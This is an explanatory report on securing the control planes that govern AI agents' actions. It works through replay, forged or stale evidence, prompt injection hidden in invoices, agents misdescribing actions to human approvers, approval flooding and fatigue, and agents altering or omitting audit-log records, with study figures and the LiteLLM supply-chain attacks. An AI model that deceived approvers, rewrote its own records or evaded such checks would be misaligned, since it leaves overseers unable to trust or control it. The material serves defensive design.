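In a replay attack, someone captures a genuine credential or decision and submits it again. If the engine has allowed a payment of $8,400 and the enforcement point accepts the same "allow" ten times, the company pays $84,000. According to AEGIS, the attack requires that the system fail to check a timestamp or a nonce, which is a value meant to be accepted only once.

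The *threat model* for AIP, a project that restricts which tools agents may call, describes a defense against replayed tokens. Each token contains a unique nonce. The software that checks the token rejects it if the nonce is on a list of used values, and otherwise adds the nonce to the list until the token expires. This stops a thief only after the token's owner has used it, though the documentation claims that a stolen token fails immediately on replay. If the thief uses the token first, the software accepts it. And if a company runs two enforcement points with separate lists, each may accept the same token once.

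Tying the decision to one particular action also helps. AEGIS computes a hash from the request, the policy version, the risk factors and the level of trust in whoever is acting. If the enforcement point checks that hash against the action about to run, an attacker cannot use permission to pay the paper supplier $8,400 to pay someone else. The nonce is still necessary because without it, a second payment of $8,400 to the same supplier would also match.

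### False descriptions and missing context

A request can satisfy the wording of a policy while violating its purpose. In one of AEGIS's examples, the policy permits log queries for "operational" purposes, and the attacker labels data theft as operational analysis. The control plane should not rely on the agent for this label, just as it should not rely on the agent's reported confidence. The purchasing company could instead check whether the receiving account is on its own list.

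The control plane can also make a wrong decision when a rule depends on earlier events and the record of them is false or imprecise. Kaptein and colleagues propose a rule that blocks a high-risk agent's external action unless the record of its earlier steps contains a human approval. If the agent can write "approved" into that record, or if an approval of one payment counts for the next, the control plane will apply the rule correctly and still release a payment that no one approved. The approval service should write the approval entry itself and name the payment it covers.

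Missing context can be as harmful as false context. Zhang and colleagues gave several agents fragments of a protected record, each harmless when checked alone. Another agent could combine the fragments and propose sending the whole record to a forbidden destination. When the reviewing software examined each fragment separately, it let through 413 of 480 forbidden actions (86%). When it examined them together, it let through none. The system completed the same 459 of 480 authorised cases in both conditions. The researchers built these fragments to test the mechanism, so the 86% rate doesn't measure how common the problem is. When agents wrote their own messages around the assigned fragments, a forbidden record emerged in only 3 of 60 pairs of runs.

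The software in this experiment handled an action as usual if it could not identify the record. It therefore failed open for lack of information, even though the engine was running. Blocking such actions would be safer, but it would also stop legitimate ones.

### False and outdated evidence

VeriWeave, the system by Mohsenzadegan and colleagues that can require evidence before it allows an action, decides in a fixed order.

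1. If any matching rule denies the action, the result is "deny".
2. Otherwise, if a matching rule requires review, if required evidence is missing, or if no rule matches, the result is "review" and the action goes to a person.
3. In all other cases, the result is "allow".

In VeriWeave, the order of the rules in the policy file makes no difference, and a permissive rule cannot override a prohibition. A trained scoring formula rates each document on its source's authority, its signature, whether it is current, and whether it contradicts other documents. VeriWeave accepts a document if its score reaches a threshold and its type is one the rule requires, but the score does not authorise the action.

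Mohsenzadegan and colleagues tested seven kinds of attack. The examples below apply them to the purchasing company.

| Attack | Example | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Stale evidence | Last year's approval of a supplier | Check that the document is current |
| Forged signature | An order with false signature details | Reject documents that fail the signature or quality check |
| Citation laundering | An unofficial memo that quotes the payment policy at length | Score the authority of the source as well as the content |
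| Evidence flooding | Ten weak documents instead of one approved order | Require an accepted document of each type, whatever the total |
| Contradictory evidence | An approved order and a later notice cancelling it | Detect the conflict and send the case to review |
| Policy downgrade | A request for a decision under the January policy | Check the version and the date |
| Tool substitution | A standing order instead of a transfer | Check the context, and review unknown actions |

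Mohsenzadegan and colleagues claim that removing evidence can never produce a new "allow". This holds when the rule required the missing document, but it seems too strong when documents conflict. If VeriWeave rejects the order because of the cancellation notice, an agent that submits only the order may get its payment approved. The control plane should therefore fetch the order's current status from the purchasing system instead of relying on the documents the agent selects.

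### How well VeriWeave did

Mohsenzadegan and colleagues tested VeriWeave on GovernBench, a set of 60,000 synthetic cases from public administration, healthcare, finance, software engineering and office work, generated in 30 independent batches. They compared VeriWeave with role-based access control (RBAC), which decides by a person's or agent's role, and attribute-based access control (ABAC), which also considers properties of the request. Attack success is the share of attacked cases that the system allowed when it should have reviewed or denied them.

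| System | Correct decisions | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| RBAC | 58.6% | 71.4% |
| ABAC | 49.5% | 85.7% |
| VeriWeave | 98.9% | 0% |

The same researchers wrote the attacks, the correct answers and the defence. The correct answers follow the same ideas about evidence and review that VeriWeave enforces, and the two baselines cannot represent those ideas. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues acknowledge both points. The results show that VeriWeave works as intended on cases its designers thought of, but not how it would fare against an attacker who had studied it.

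The tests that removed one control at a time are more informative. Without the evidence requirement, attack success rose from zero to 57%. It rose to 14% without the rule that sends unknown actions to review, and to 0.7% without the contradiction check. Attack success stayed at zero without the control that applies the policy version in force at the time, although the share of all cases wrongly allowed rose to 6.7%. The published figures therefore do not show that version checks stopped the downgrade attacks, since another control may have caught them.

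### Rules compared with a language model

A company could instead ask a language model to make the decision. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues compared the two approaches on a separate set of 150 constructed cases based on EU and Austrian regulation. Two people labelled the cases independently, without seeing the systems' answers, and agreed on all 150. They labelled 80 actions as allowed, 20 as needing review and 50 as denied.

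The model, Gemma 4 31B, matched the people's decisions in 146 cases. VeriWeave and two established policy engines, OPA and Cedar, each matched 120. None of the four allowed an action that the people had reviewed or denied.

Each rule-based system unnecessarily sent 30 of the 80 legitimate actions to a person for review. Gemma did this only once, but it also sent three actions to review that it should have denied. A reviewer might stop those three or might approve them by mistake.

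This is a good result for the model, but it covers little of the security question. The GovernBench tests with adversarial evidence did not include Gemma. OPA and Cedar ran equivalent versions of the study's policy, so the three identical scores mostly measure how cautious that policy was. There was no wrong "allow" among 70 cases, but the true rate of wrong "allow" decisions on similar cases could still be about 4%.

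Rules and models suit different checks. A rule can determine exactly whether a payment exceeds $10,000, whether the account matches the stored one and whether an order has expired, and it gives the same answer every time. It errs when its facts are false, when nobody foresaw the case, or when it is worded so cautiously that it sends ordinary work to review. A model can judge whether the goods on an invoice resemble what the clerk asked for, which is hard to write as a rule. But it can misread a policy or apply only part of it, which Joshi and colleagues call "security reasoning drift".

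A model's judgement may also depend on how somebody phrases a request. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent refused to reveal a social security number from an email when asked for it directly, but disclosed it when asked to forward the whole email. A rule that labelled the email confidential would have treated both requests alike. The content that a model-based judge assesses can also influence its decision, because language models process instructions and data in the same form (*Caging the Agents*, 2026).

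The two approaches can work together if the model's answer has only a limited effect on the decision. Kaptein and colleagues would record a judging model's answer as another step in the agent's path, which deterministic policies can then consider. In the purchasing company, the model could compare each invoice with the clerk's request and move a suspicious payment from "allow" to "review", but it could not release a payment held by the $10,000 rule. If an invoice misled the model, the company would lose only the extra check. However, a false invoice for $9,000 might still go through unless a rule also required a matching order.

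## How might human approvers be misled or worn down?

When a rule sends a payment to a person for approval, an attacker can also manipulate that person. At the purchasing company, the approver is the finance manager, who must approve any invoice above $10,000. An attacker might deceive her about a payment, overwhelm her with requests, approach her when she is in a hurry, or persuade her to approve the payment. The attacker may also reuse an approval she gave for something else, without contacting her.

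### What an approval has to bind together

An approval has to name the exact action, its target and parameters, the requester, the approver and an expiry time. If the manager approves a transfer of $12,400 to the paper supplier, for example, each missing item leaves a gap in that approval.

| Missing item | What could happen |
|---|---|
| Action | The approval of one transfer also releases a standing order |
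| Target and parameters | The $12,400 goes to a different account |
| Requester | Another agent presents the approval as its own |
| Approver | A clerk, or the agent itself, answers for the manager |
| Expiry time | The payment goes out a month later, after the company has cancelled the order |

The control plane can store all of this as a record

*B* = (*h*(*a*), *r*, *m*, *t*, *n*),

where *h*(*a*) is a hash of the complete action, including its target and parameters, *r* is the requester, *m* is the approver, *t* is the expiry time and *n* is a single-use nonce. The enforcement point releases an action *a*′ for that requester only if *h*(*a*′) = *h*(*a*), *m* has the authority to approve it, *t* has not passed and *n* is unused.

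*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) compares this with European payment rules, under which the code a payer enters is valid only for the amount and payee the payer sees. The paper adds a second condition, that someone who controls the agent must not be able to produce the approval. An agent in the *Agents of Chaos* exercise failed to meet this condition when it asked for confirmation before a destructive reset and the outsider who had requested the reset gave it.

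Kodathala and colleagues also audited ten agent runtimes. In eight approval mechanisms, they could measure binding, which means that only the action the person approved can run. Three mechanisms had it, one had it partially, and four let somebody change the action after it was approved. In five mechanisms, restoring an earlier saved state of the task made the same approval work twice. These results describe the mechanisms as documented, and a careful developer could close several of the gaps.

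### When the display differs from the payment

Binding does not help if the approver sees a false description. Suppose text hidden in an invoice leads the purchasing agent to propose a $12,400 transfer to a fraudster. The approval screen shows the agent's summary, "Pay the paper supplier $12,400 for this month's invoice", and the manager approves. The hash matches because the control plane had bound the request to the fraudulent transfer.

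A misleading request can misstate an action, omit part of it, or surround the harmful detail with harmless ones. To counter this, the control plane generates a trusted display from the action itself. For the manager, it would show the account number, the amount and a warning that the company has never paid this account. Any explanation from the agent would appear separately, labelled as unverified.

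Kodathala and colleagues tested this with an agent that lied about its actions, using 609 task-attack pairs from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection. Attacks succeeded in 54% of cases when the approver read the agent's description and in 3% when it read a trusted display. But the approver was a program that compared every displayed detail with the task, which no person does reliably. The trusted display made no difference for a simulated approver who believed the agent's explanation whenever it was shown, until the researchers removed the explanation, which cut the success rate to 5%. It therefore seems safer to leave the explanation out, at least for payments.

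An approval request can be accurate and still omit information the approver needs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who allows an agent to send only summary totals to an external auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a report and asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient and file name are correct, but the approver cannot tell from the request that the file contains forbidden data.

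Eighty unpaid volunteers were each asked to make 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
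| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Volunteers approved clearly fewer unsafe requests when they were shown more information. Whether arranging that information better also helped is less certain, because the adjusted improvement between the last two displays was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When a violation depended on several linked steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of those two displays. Half the requests were unsafe, a far higher share than a real approver would see, so the volunteers had more reason to stay alert.

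### Overload, time pressure and persuasion

Suppose the company's control plane sends 2% of its 100,000 daily actions to a person. At 30 seconds each, those 2,000 requests would take about 16.7 hours, more than two people could finish in eight-hour days without a break. If the finance manager had to clear them alone in an eight-hour day, she would have 14.4 seconds for each. When given the short description, the volunteers took longer than that and still approved more than half of the unsafe requests.

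An attacker who controls an agent can add to approvers' workload by flooding them with requests. Kodathala and colleagues could measure flooding in seven mechanisms, none of which limited the number of requests within a run. In their simulations, adding limits reduced the success rate of a flooding attack from 100% to between 45% and 60%. The rate didn't fall further because each remaining request still had some chance of approval.

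Time pressure can lead an approver to make a mistake even when there is only one request. An attacker might time a false invoice to reach the manager just before the Friday payment deadline. Microsoft lists unsafe decisions under time pressure among the risks that remain even with its toolkit's controls in place. In the interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a software practitioner admitted that they often approved requests without much thought because they were "in a rush to deliver something or to finish something".

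Social engineering targets the approver directly. A caller posing as the supplier might tell the manager that the supplier's bank account has changed. When the new account appears on her screen, she knowingly approves it, so a trusted display does not protect her. She needs a procedure for checking the change, such as phoning the supplier on a number the company already had.

### What the approval rate can and cannot tell

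Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier account, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, puts the figure at 93%. Neither figure proves that users review carelessly, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 3% deserved refusal. If ten of the purchasing company's 2,000 daily requests are fraudulent, a perfect reviewer approves 99.5% and someone who approves everything without reading it approves 100%, so their approval rates are almost the same.

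A better test is to plant a request that the reviewer ought to refuse. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain the drop, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the two rates come from different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start.

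The testers were not working on their own code, and approving the command had no consequences. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not what for. People may take more care with their own company's money, so the 13.6% figure may not hold for human review in general. It is still strong evidence that many people approve prompts without reading them.

Anthropic ran the study to compare people with auto mode, in which a model-based classifier checks actions instead of asking the user. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. In the earlier account, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls and missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data. It also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

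Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users were not randomly assigned to the two modes and a model graded the harm. All these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product.

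*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agent-written code in their ordinary work. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half, and comments per review fell by 22% between the first and last tenths. The researchers think habituation explains this best, partly because approval of human-written code in the same projects did not rise. But they did not measure the quality of the agents' code, and better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments.

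Reviewers may not notice their own lapses. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced hidden defects. When they missed a defect, they were often highly confident, so asking the finance manager whether she reads her requests carefully would not show whether she does. The company could instead send her occasional false requests, with payment disabled, and count how many she catches.

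### Fewer requests

The most direct way to reduce overload is to ask for approval less often. Microsoft recommends explicit approval for destructive, financial or identity-sensitive actions, which excludes most of an agent's actions. If the purchasing company cut its 2,000 requests to 100, the manager could spend two minutes on each and finish in 3.3 hours.

The company could also ask her to approve a plan instead of every step. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, describe this as one way to reduce fatigue. Anthropic reports that its users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual prompts. That suggests people engage more with plans, although many of the rejections may be about the plan's quality rather than safety.

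If the company doesn't reduce the number of approval requests, users will do it themselves. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports in the sample, and in 80 of these the agent's actions had automatic approval. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts bypassed. An "always allow" button has a similar effect, since one hasty click can approve many later actions. If the manager wants a standing approval for the paper supplier, the control plane should restrict it to a specific account and set a maximum amount, a number of uses and an end date.

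Reducing approval requests is also risky, because an attacker will look for actions that no longer need approval. In Kodathala and colleagues' simulation of an approver who gets tired, attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when every action needed approval, in 31% when only amounts and new payees did, and in 62% when nothing did. The ranking changed with the assumptions about fatigue. In the 31% case, most successful attacks used actions that the policy allowed without approval.

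### A second person and a delay

None of these studies tests separation of duties or delayed execution for agents' actions, so the case for both rests on reasoning. Separation of duties means no one person controls every step of a payment. In the purchasing company, whoever can change a supplier's bank details should not be able to approve payments to that supplier, so that a caller would have to deceive two employees instead of one.

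A second approver may add less protection than expected. If two approvers each caught 13.6% of bad requests independently, together they would catch about 25% (1 − 0.864²). They would catch fewer if both read the same false summary, or if each relied on the other to check. The second approver should therefore work from a different source, such as the original purchase order. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and checking long runs of approvals, which would also help reveal an approver who has stopped reading.

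Delayed execution gives people time to find a mistake before the money leaves. The company could hold any large payment to a new account until the next morning and notify both the manager and the employee who deals with the supplier. This removes much of the advantage of a last-minute request, but only if somebody reads the notice. The approval has to stay valid through the delay, and before releasing the payment, the enforcement point has to check again that the order is still open and the account hasn't changed. Emergencies need an exception, but an attacker will try to use it, so a second person should have to agree to it.

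### The case for keeping human approval

The testers' 13.6% is a poor result, but it comes from people answering a stream of routine prompts. With better information and more time, Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused about three-quarters of the unsafe requests. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants did eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing an agent. According to Hossain and colleagues' summary, oversight helped people avoid manipulative interfaces but narrowed their attention and added mental effort.

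A person can also find out things that the control plane has no record of. The finance manager may know that the paper supplier closed last month, or she can phone and ask. Anthropic found that in most of the missed cases it examined, the automated alternative, a classifier, had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised the action. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

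The purchasing company could let software handle routine requests and send only large or unusual payments to the manager, giving her enough time to investigate them. Her approval should not override hard limits, such as a ban on payments to unverified accounts.

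## How might the record of what happened be altered or silenced?

An attacker who gets a forbidden payment through may also want to alter or delete the audit record of it. AEGIS gives the motive as hiding policy violations. Another motive is to shift the blame, for example by entering the finance manager as the approver of a payment she never saw. Damaged records also delay the response. If the purchasing company can't tell which of last week's payments were false, it has to check all of them with the bank before the agent can resume.

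A false history can also cause later decisions to be wrong. Tallam's reasoning plane uses its past decisions as an input, and any rule that adds up payments depends on records of them. Suppose the agent has paid $8,000 in two equal parts on a $12,000 invoice. If an attacker deletes the record of the second payment, the running total falls to $4,000, and the rule allows the third payment.

The attacker may also be the agent itself, like those in the Hugging Face incident that wanted to change their own records.

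Someone may alter or delete a record after the control plane has stored it. The control plane may also fail to create a record, or there may be so many records that nobody can find the relevant one. Cryptography helps a great deal against alteration and deletion, but hardly at all against the other two problems.

### How a hash chain works

In a hash chain, each record's hash, or fingerprint, depends on the record before it as well as on its own content. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for authorising agents' actions from a separate machine, calculates it as

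*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *i*, *r*ᵢ),

where *H* is a standard hash function, *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous record's hash, *i* is the record's number and *r*ᵢ is its content. For three payments, the chain works like this:

1. The chain starts from a fixed value, *h*₀.
2. The control plane hashes *h*₀, the number 1 and the first record, a payment of $8,400. It stores the result, *h*₁, with the record.
3. It hashes *h*₁, the number 2 and the second record to get *h*₂, then uses *h*₂ in the same way for the third.
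4. An auditor later repeats the calculation from *h*₀ and looks for the first place where the stored and calculated values differ.

If someone changes $8,400 to $840, the auditor calculates a different *h*₁ and finds the mismatch. Replacing *h*₁ as well does not hide the change, because the second record does not match the new *h*₁. Deleting the second record leaves a gap in the numbering, and the third record refers to a hash that is no longer in the log.

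A bare hash chain contains no secret, so someone who can write to the whole log can change a record and recalculate every later hash, and the new chain will pass the auditor's check. According to *aiAuthZ*, an auditor can detect such a rewrite only by comparing the log with a copy of its latest hash kept elsewhere.

### Signatures and outside attestation

The control plane can sign each record with a private key, so that an attacker without the key cannot produce a valid replacement. A keyed hash, which mixes a secret into the calculation, has a similar effect. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports that a system using a keyed hash chain detected all 500 attempts to tamper with ten-entry logs. However, the 100 deletions among them all removed a middle entry, so the test did not cover deletion from the end of the log, which is the easiest kind to hide.

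Like the signature on a policy file, a record's signature shows where it came from and that it is unaltered, but not that its content is true. If a compromised tool falsely reports that the money went to the paper supplier, the control plane will still sign the record. An attacker who takes over the machine that holds the key can also sign new false records. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a recording system for agents whose guarantees cover only entries written before such a break-in.

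For outside attestation, the control plane regularly sends the latest hash, called the head of the chain, to an independent party that stores it with the time. Because the head depends on every earlier record, the stored copy shows that those records existed in a particular form by that time, and it exposes any later change to them. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that a log that only accepts additions is weaker protection if the company's own administrators run it, because an auditor still has to trust them.

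Attestation also helps against someone who keeps two versions of a log and shows them to different auditors. Each version is internally valid, and Bindschaedler and colleagues could detect the second only after publishing the heads of the first on a public blockchain. If the party that stores the heads might also show different heads to different people, several independent witnesses can sign each head before anyone accepts it, as in *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for recording agent runs.

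The table applies when the attacker does not have the signing key and the outside party received a head after the record in question was written.

| What the attacker does | Bare chain | Signed chain | Chain with attested head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits one old record | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Edits a record and recalculates all later hashes | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| Deletes the last record | Missed | Missed | Detected |
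| Stops a record from being written | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Has a false record written from the start | Missed | Missed | Missed |

### The 2,000 deletion trials

Nothing in a hash chain refers to its last record, so an attacker can delete that record, or the last ten together, and every remaining hash will still match.

Tallam deleted one randomly chosen record from a log in each of 2,000 trials. The chain detected 88.2% of the deletions on its own and all of them with periodic attestation of its head.

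The 88.2% detection rate depends on the length of the logs. If an attacker deletes one record at random from a log of *n*, the chain misses the deletion only when that record is the last one, so it detects the deletion with probability 1 − 1/*n*. Tallam does not give the log length alongside the result. Solving 1 − 1/*n* = 0.882 gives *n* ≈ 8.5, so logs of eight records (87.5%), nine records (88.9%) or a mixture of lengths would fit. For a log of the purchasing company's 100,000 daily actions, the formula gives 99.999%.

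Bindschaedler and colleagues found that a bare chain detected 90% of deletions in a log of 10,000 records. The figure is 90% because they tried ten positions and one was the end of the log, where a bare chain never detects a deletion. It is a poor guide to how often a bare chain would catch a real attacker, who would not choose a record at random. Immediately after a fraudulent payment, its record is the last one in the log, so the attacker could delete it without the chain detecting it.

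Despite the perfect score with attestation, an attacker can still remove records written after the latest attested head without trace, because a head protects only the records before it. If the company publishes a head every 100 records and writes one record a second, the exposed period is 100 seconds. With a head every 1,000 records, it is about 17 minutes. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that the shorter interval would cost $2.30 per 100,000 records on a cheap blockchain, or about $2 a day for the purchasing company.

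For large payments, the company could remove the exposed period by attesting the record of the decision before the enforcement point releases the money. An attacker may also try to block the attestations, so the outside party should raise an alarm when one is late.

### Records that were never written

In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security firm Pistachio noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's documents, could summarise a file without properly recording this in the audit log. heise online's *AI assistant* reports that the log contained only an empty entry, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* says there was no entry. Either way, a company using Copilot had no usable record that it had read the file. Pistachio's *Copilot broke your audit log* gives the example of an employee who takes files before leaving to start a competitor.

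Microsoft reportedly rated the flaw "important" and fixed it on 17 August 2025. It patched Copilot itself but told Korman it would not notify customers, according to Neowin's *Microsoft Copilot's quiet flaw exposes audit log failures*. The patch could not restore entries that had never been written, and customers who did not know about the flaw had no reason to doubt their older logs. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) records no specific harm, but this is only mildly reassuring because an investigator would have needed the missing entries to find any.

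A hash chain can verify even when the record omits text or contains invented text. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Hearsay* by adding a hash chain to the record of aider, a coding agent. They then made the software that runs the agent leave out the model's reply in 14 runs and insert an invented sentence in another 14. The chain verified in all 28 runs.

Records can also be incomplete without tampering. In 19 of 28 runs with another coding agent, SWE-agent, Dai and colleagues found that the record lacked tool calls the model had requested. The software had refused certain replies without recording the replies or the refusals. The refused calls had no effect, but a company cannot watch for repeated refusals without a record of them.

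Reading a record carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second source. Given 115 records with one alteration each, the best of three language models flagged 49% as altered and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Panels of three people flagged 37% of the altered records and wrongly flagged 10% of the originals.

Numbering log entries can reveal some omissions. *HANSARD* (2026), an architecture for investigating agents' actions, keeps a separate sequence of numbers for each channel, such as tool calls or messages between agents. If the log contains tool calls 41, 42 and 44, investigators should check what happened to 43. But an action that never reaches the recorder gets no number, so a payment made directly on the bank's website leaves no gap.

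### Comparing the log with the bank statement

To find such a payment, the company has to compare its audit records with a record the agent does not write, such as the bank statement. This comparison, called reconciliation, has to work in both directions. A payment on the statement with no audit record may have bypassed the control plane, or its record may be missing. An audit record of a completed payment that never appears on the statement may be false.

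Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, explains why an agent's log alone cannot show that every payment was approved. Suppose the agent made two approved payments and logged both. If it had also made a third, unapproved payment and left it out, the log would be identical, so no analysis of the log could distinguish the two cases, however securely the agent signed it. If the record of approvals is complete, one unapproved payment on the bank statement shows that somebody broke the rule requiring approval. To show that nobody broke it, the company needs a source that would have revealed any payment missing from the log.

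A mismatch still needs investigation. In Zhao's constructed example, an agent's signed log passes every check and lists three outgoing emails, but the mail gateway lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth by another route, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The purchasing company can rule out a shared account by giving the agent its own bank login. It can also put each audit record's number in the payment reference, so that payments are easier to match to records.

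Missing records call for similar caution. In another of Zhao's examples, the approval log for the relevant hour was lost when the company moved its storage. The missing log does not prove that nobody gave approval, so Zhao leaves that question open and treats the loss as a separate failure.

Dai and colleagues tested a two-way comparison between agents' records and an independent log, which covered the messages between an agent's software and its model as well as the processes and file changes on the machine. They set the matching rules before the test runs. The comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and reported no false additions in 84 unaltered records. It reported omissions in 15 of those 84, but these were real gaps in SWE-agent's records. The test covered short coding tasks, so it is weak evidence of how many false alarms the comparison would raise on records of a company's payments.

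Dai and colleagues then gave a language model the matching rules and asked it to add entries that the comparison would miss. It succeeded 35 times by copying a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record. They prevented this by letting each genuine sentence match only one entry. The company needs the same rule for payments, or one audit record for $8,400 could account for two transfers of that amount.

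The second source used to check the record should be as close as possible to the action's effect. For a payment, that means the bank's own statement. When Dai and colleagues made the software report a failed test as passed to both the model and the message log, the log of processes still held the test's actual result and exposed the false report in all 11 cases. Logs from a separate organisation also help if a provider is compromised.

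AEGIS recommends periodic reconciliation but does not specify how often. The purchasing company should reconcile at least daily, because it is more likely to recover a fraudulent transfer if it finds the fraud the next morning than at the end of the month.

### Keeping records findable and readable

An attacker who cannot delete a record may be able to bury it among others. A compromised agent can make thousands of harmless tool calls, each producing a genuine record that passes every integrity check. Even without these extra records, the right entry can be hard to find. When Bindschaedler and colleagues searched the text of a synthetic log for a particular policy check, they got 79 matches, only one of them relevant. Searching a structured field for the rule's name returned only the relevant entry. Their baseline was a search of a plain text log, which a mature audit system might have outperformed.

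A flood of records can also fill the storage, and the system may then stop recording or overwrite old entries. The company can give each agent a storage quota and keep payment records separate from records of routine reads. If the control plane cannot store a record of a payment, it should delay the payment, although this lets a saboteur stop payments by filling the disk.

If the company loses its only copy of the log, an attested hash shows that the log existed but cannot restore its contents. The control plane should therefore send a copy of each record to a second store as it writes the log, using an account that can add records but not change or delete them.

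Companies often have to erase old personal data, so the deletion process needs protection too. *aiAuthZ* clears the content of old records but keeps their hashes, so the chain still verifies. An attacker who could shorten the retention period might therefore erase evidence without failing any integrity check. The system also records each erasure in the chain, so an alert for unusually early or large erasures could help the company notice. The second store should apply its own retention period.

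## What if part of the control plane is itself hostile?

Published designs usually place the policy engine, its database and its keys inside the trusted computing base and defend everything else. An attacker who takes over one of those parts can approve a fraudulent payment, record it as genuine and copy the bank password, while the control plane still appears to work. Computer scientists call a component Byzantine if it may deviate from its protocol in any way, including by sending false information. A Byzantine policy engine is harder to deal with than a crashed one because it can give a single wrong answer among many correct ones.

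### How a trusted component turns hostile

An insider can change the component directly. Suppose an administrator at the purchasing company adds a few lines to the policy engine's code so that it returns "allow" for any payment to one account. The policy file keeps its valid signature because she hasn't touched it, and every other payment still gets the right decision. Requiring a second person's approval for policy changes would not stop her unless the requirement also covered changes to the engine. The insider may instead work for another company. As Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru (2026) point out in *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries*, a company may run these services in a public or private cloud, and both are open to insider threats.

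A stolen administrator key gives an outsider the administrator's power, and the logs will show the outsider's actions under the administrator's name. The key works until somebody revokes it, even if the company has deleted the file that exposed it.

An attacker can also alter the software before it reaches the company, which then installs it with full rights. Microsoft advises treating package publishing as part of the runtime security boundary. This is sound advice, but it makes the trusted computing base much larger, adding the supplier's build machines, every tool those machines run, and the accounts of the engineers who can publish a release.

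### Two altered releases of LiteLLM

In 2026, attackers twice altered releases of LiteLLM, an open-source gateway for agents. LiteLLM's *MCP Deployment Guide* calls it "a single control plane" for models, tool servers and agents. According to its *Gateway Auth Reference*, an administrator can restrict which tools a caller may use and which parameters it may fill in. By default, every authenticated caller can use every tool.

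On 24 March, an attacker published two altered versions of the LiteLLM gateway on PyPI, the public index from which developers install Python software. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) confirms that both contained malicious code in the gateway's server file. The code collected cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's.

The attacker apparently got in through Trivy, a vulnerability scanner that LiteLLM's build system ran without specifying a version. Dholakia and Jaff (2026) explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that a compromised version of the scanner could read the passwords for publishing releases, because all the build steps shared one environment where the passwords were always available. The theft was discovered when the package crashed inside a code editor, according to The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM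 got hacked with malware* (2026). A malicious version that didn't crash might have stayed available for longer.

LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's incident report gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI carried out the quarantine, so its timing is probably more accurate. Automated systems install the same package many times, so 119,000 downloads does not mean 119,000 victims. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the security firm Hudson Rock linked an archive of the stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains.

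The October attack goes back to May, when somebody at LiteLLM published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal tool for running agents. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the company noticed and removed the file but did not revoke the key. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces the path from that key to three stolen GitHub tokens and the altered release of 21 October. LiteLLM at first suspected a recently patched vulnerability.

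LiteLLM's original release check might have stopped the attacker because it required approval from an account locked to a particular device. Earlier in the week of the attack, LiteLLM had relaxed the check so that any two engineers could trigger and approve a release, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026). The attacker used one engineer's stolen token to trigger the release and another's to approve it, so no second person reviewed it, then used a third account to delete the workflow records. Requiring two signatures for a policy change has the same weakness if an attacker can copy both credentials, which is much harder when each is kept on a hardware device.

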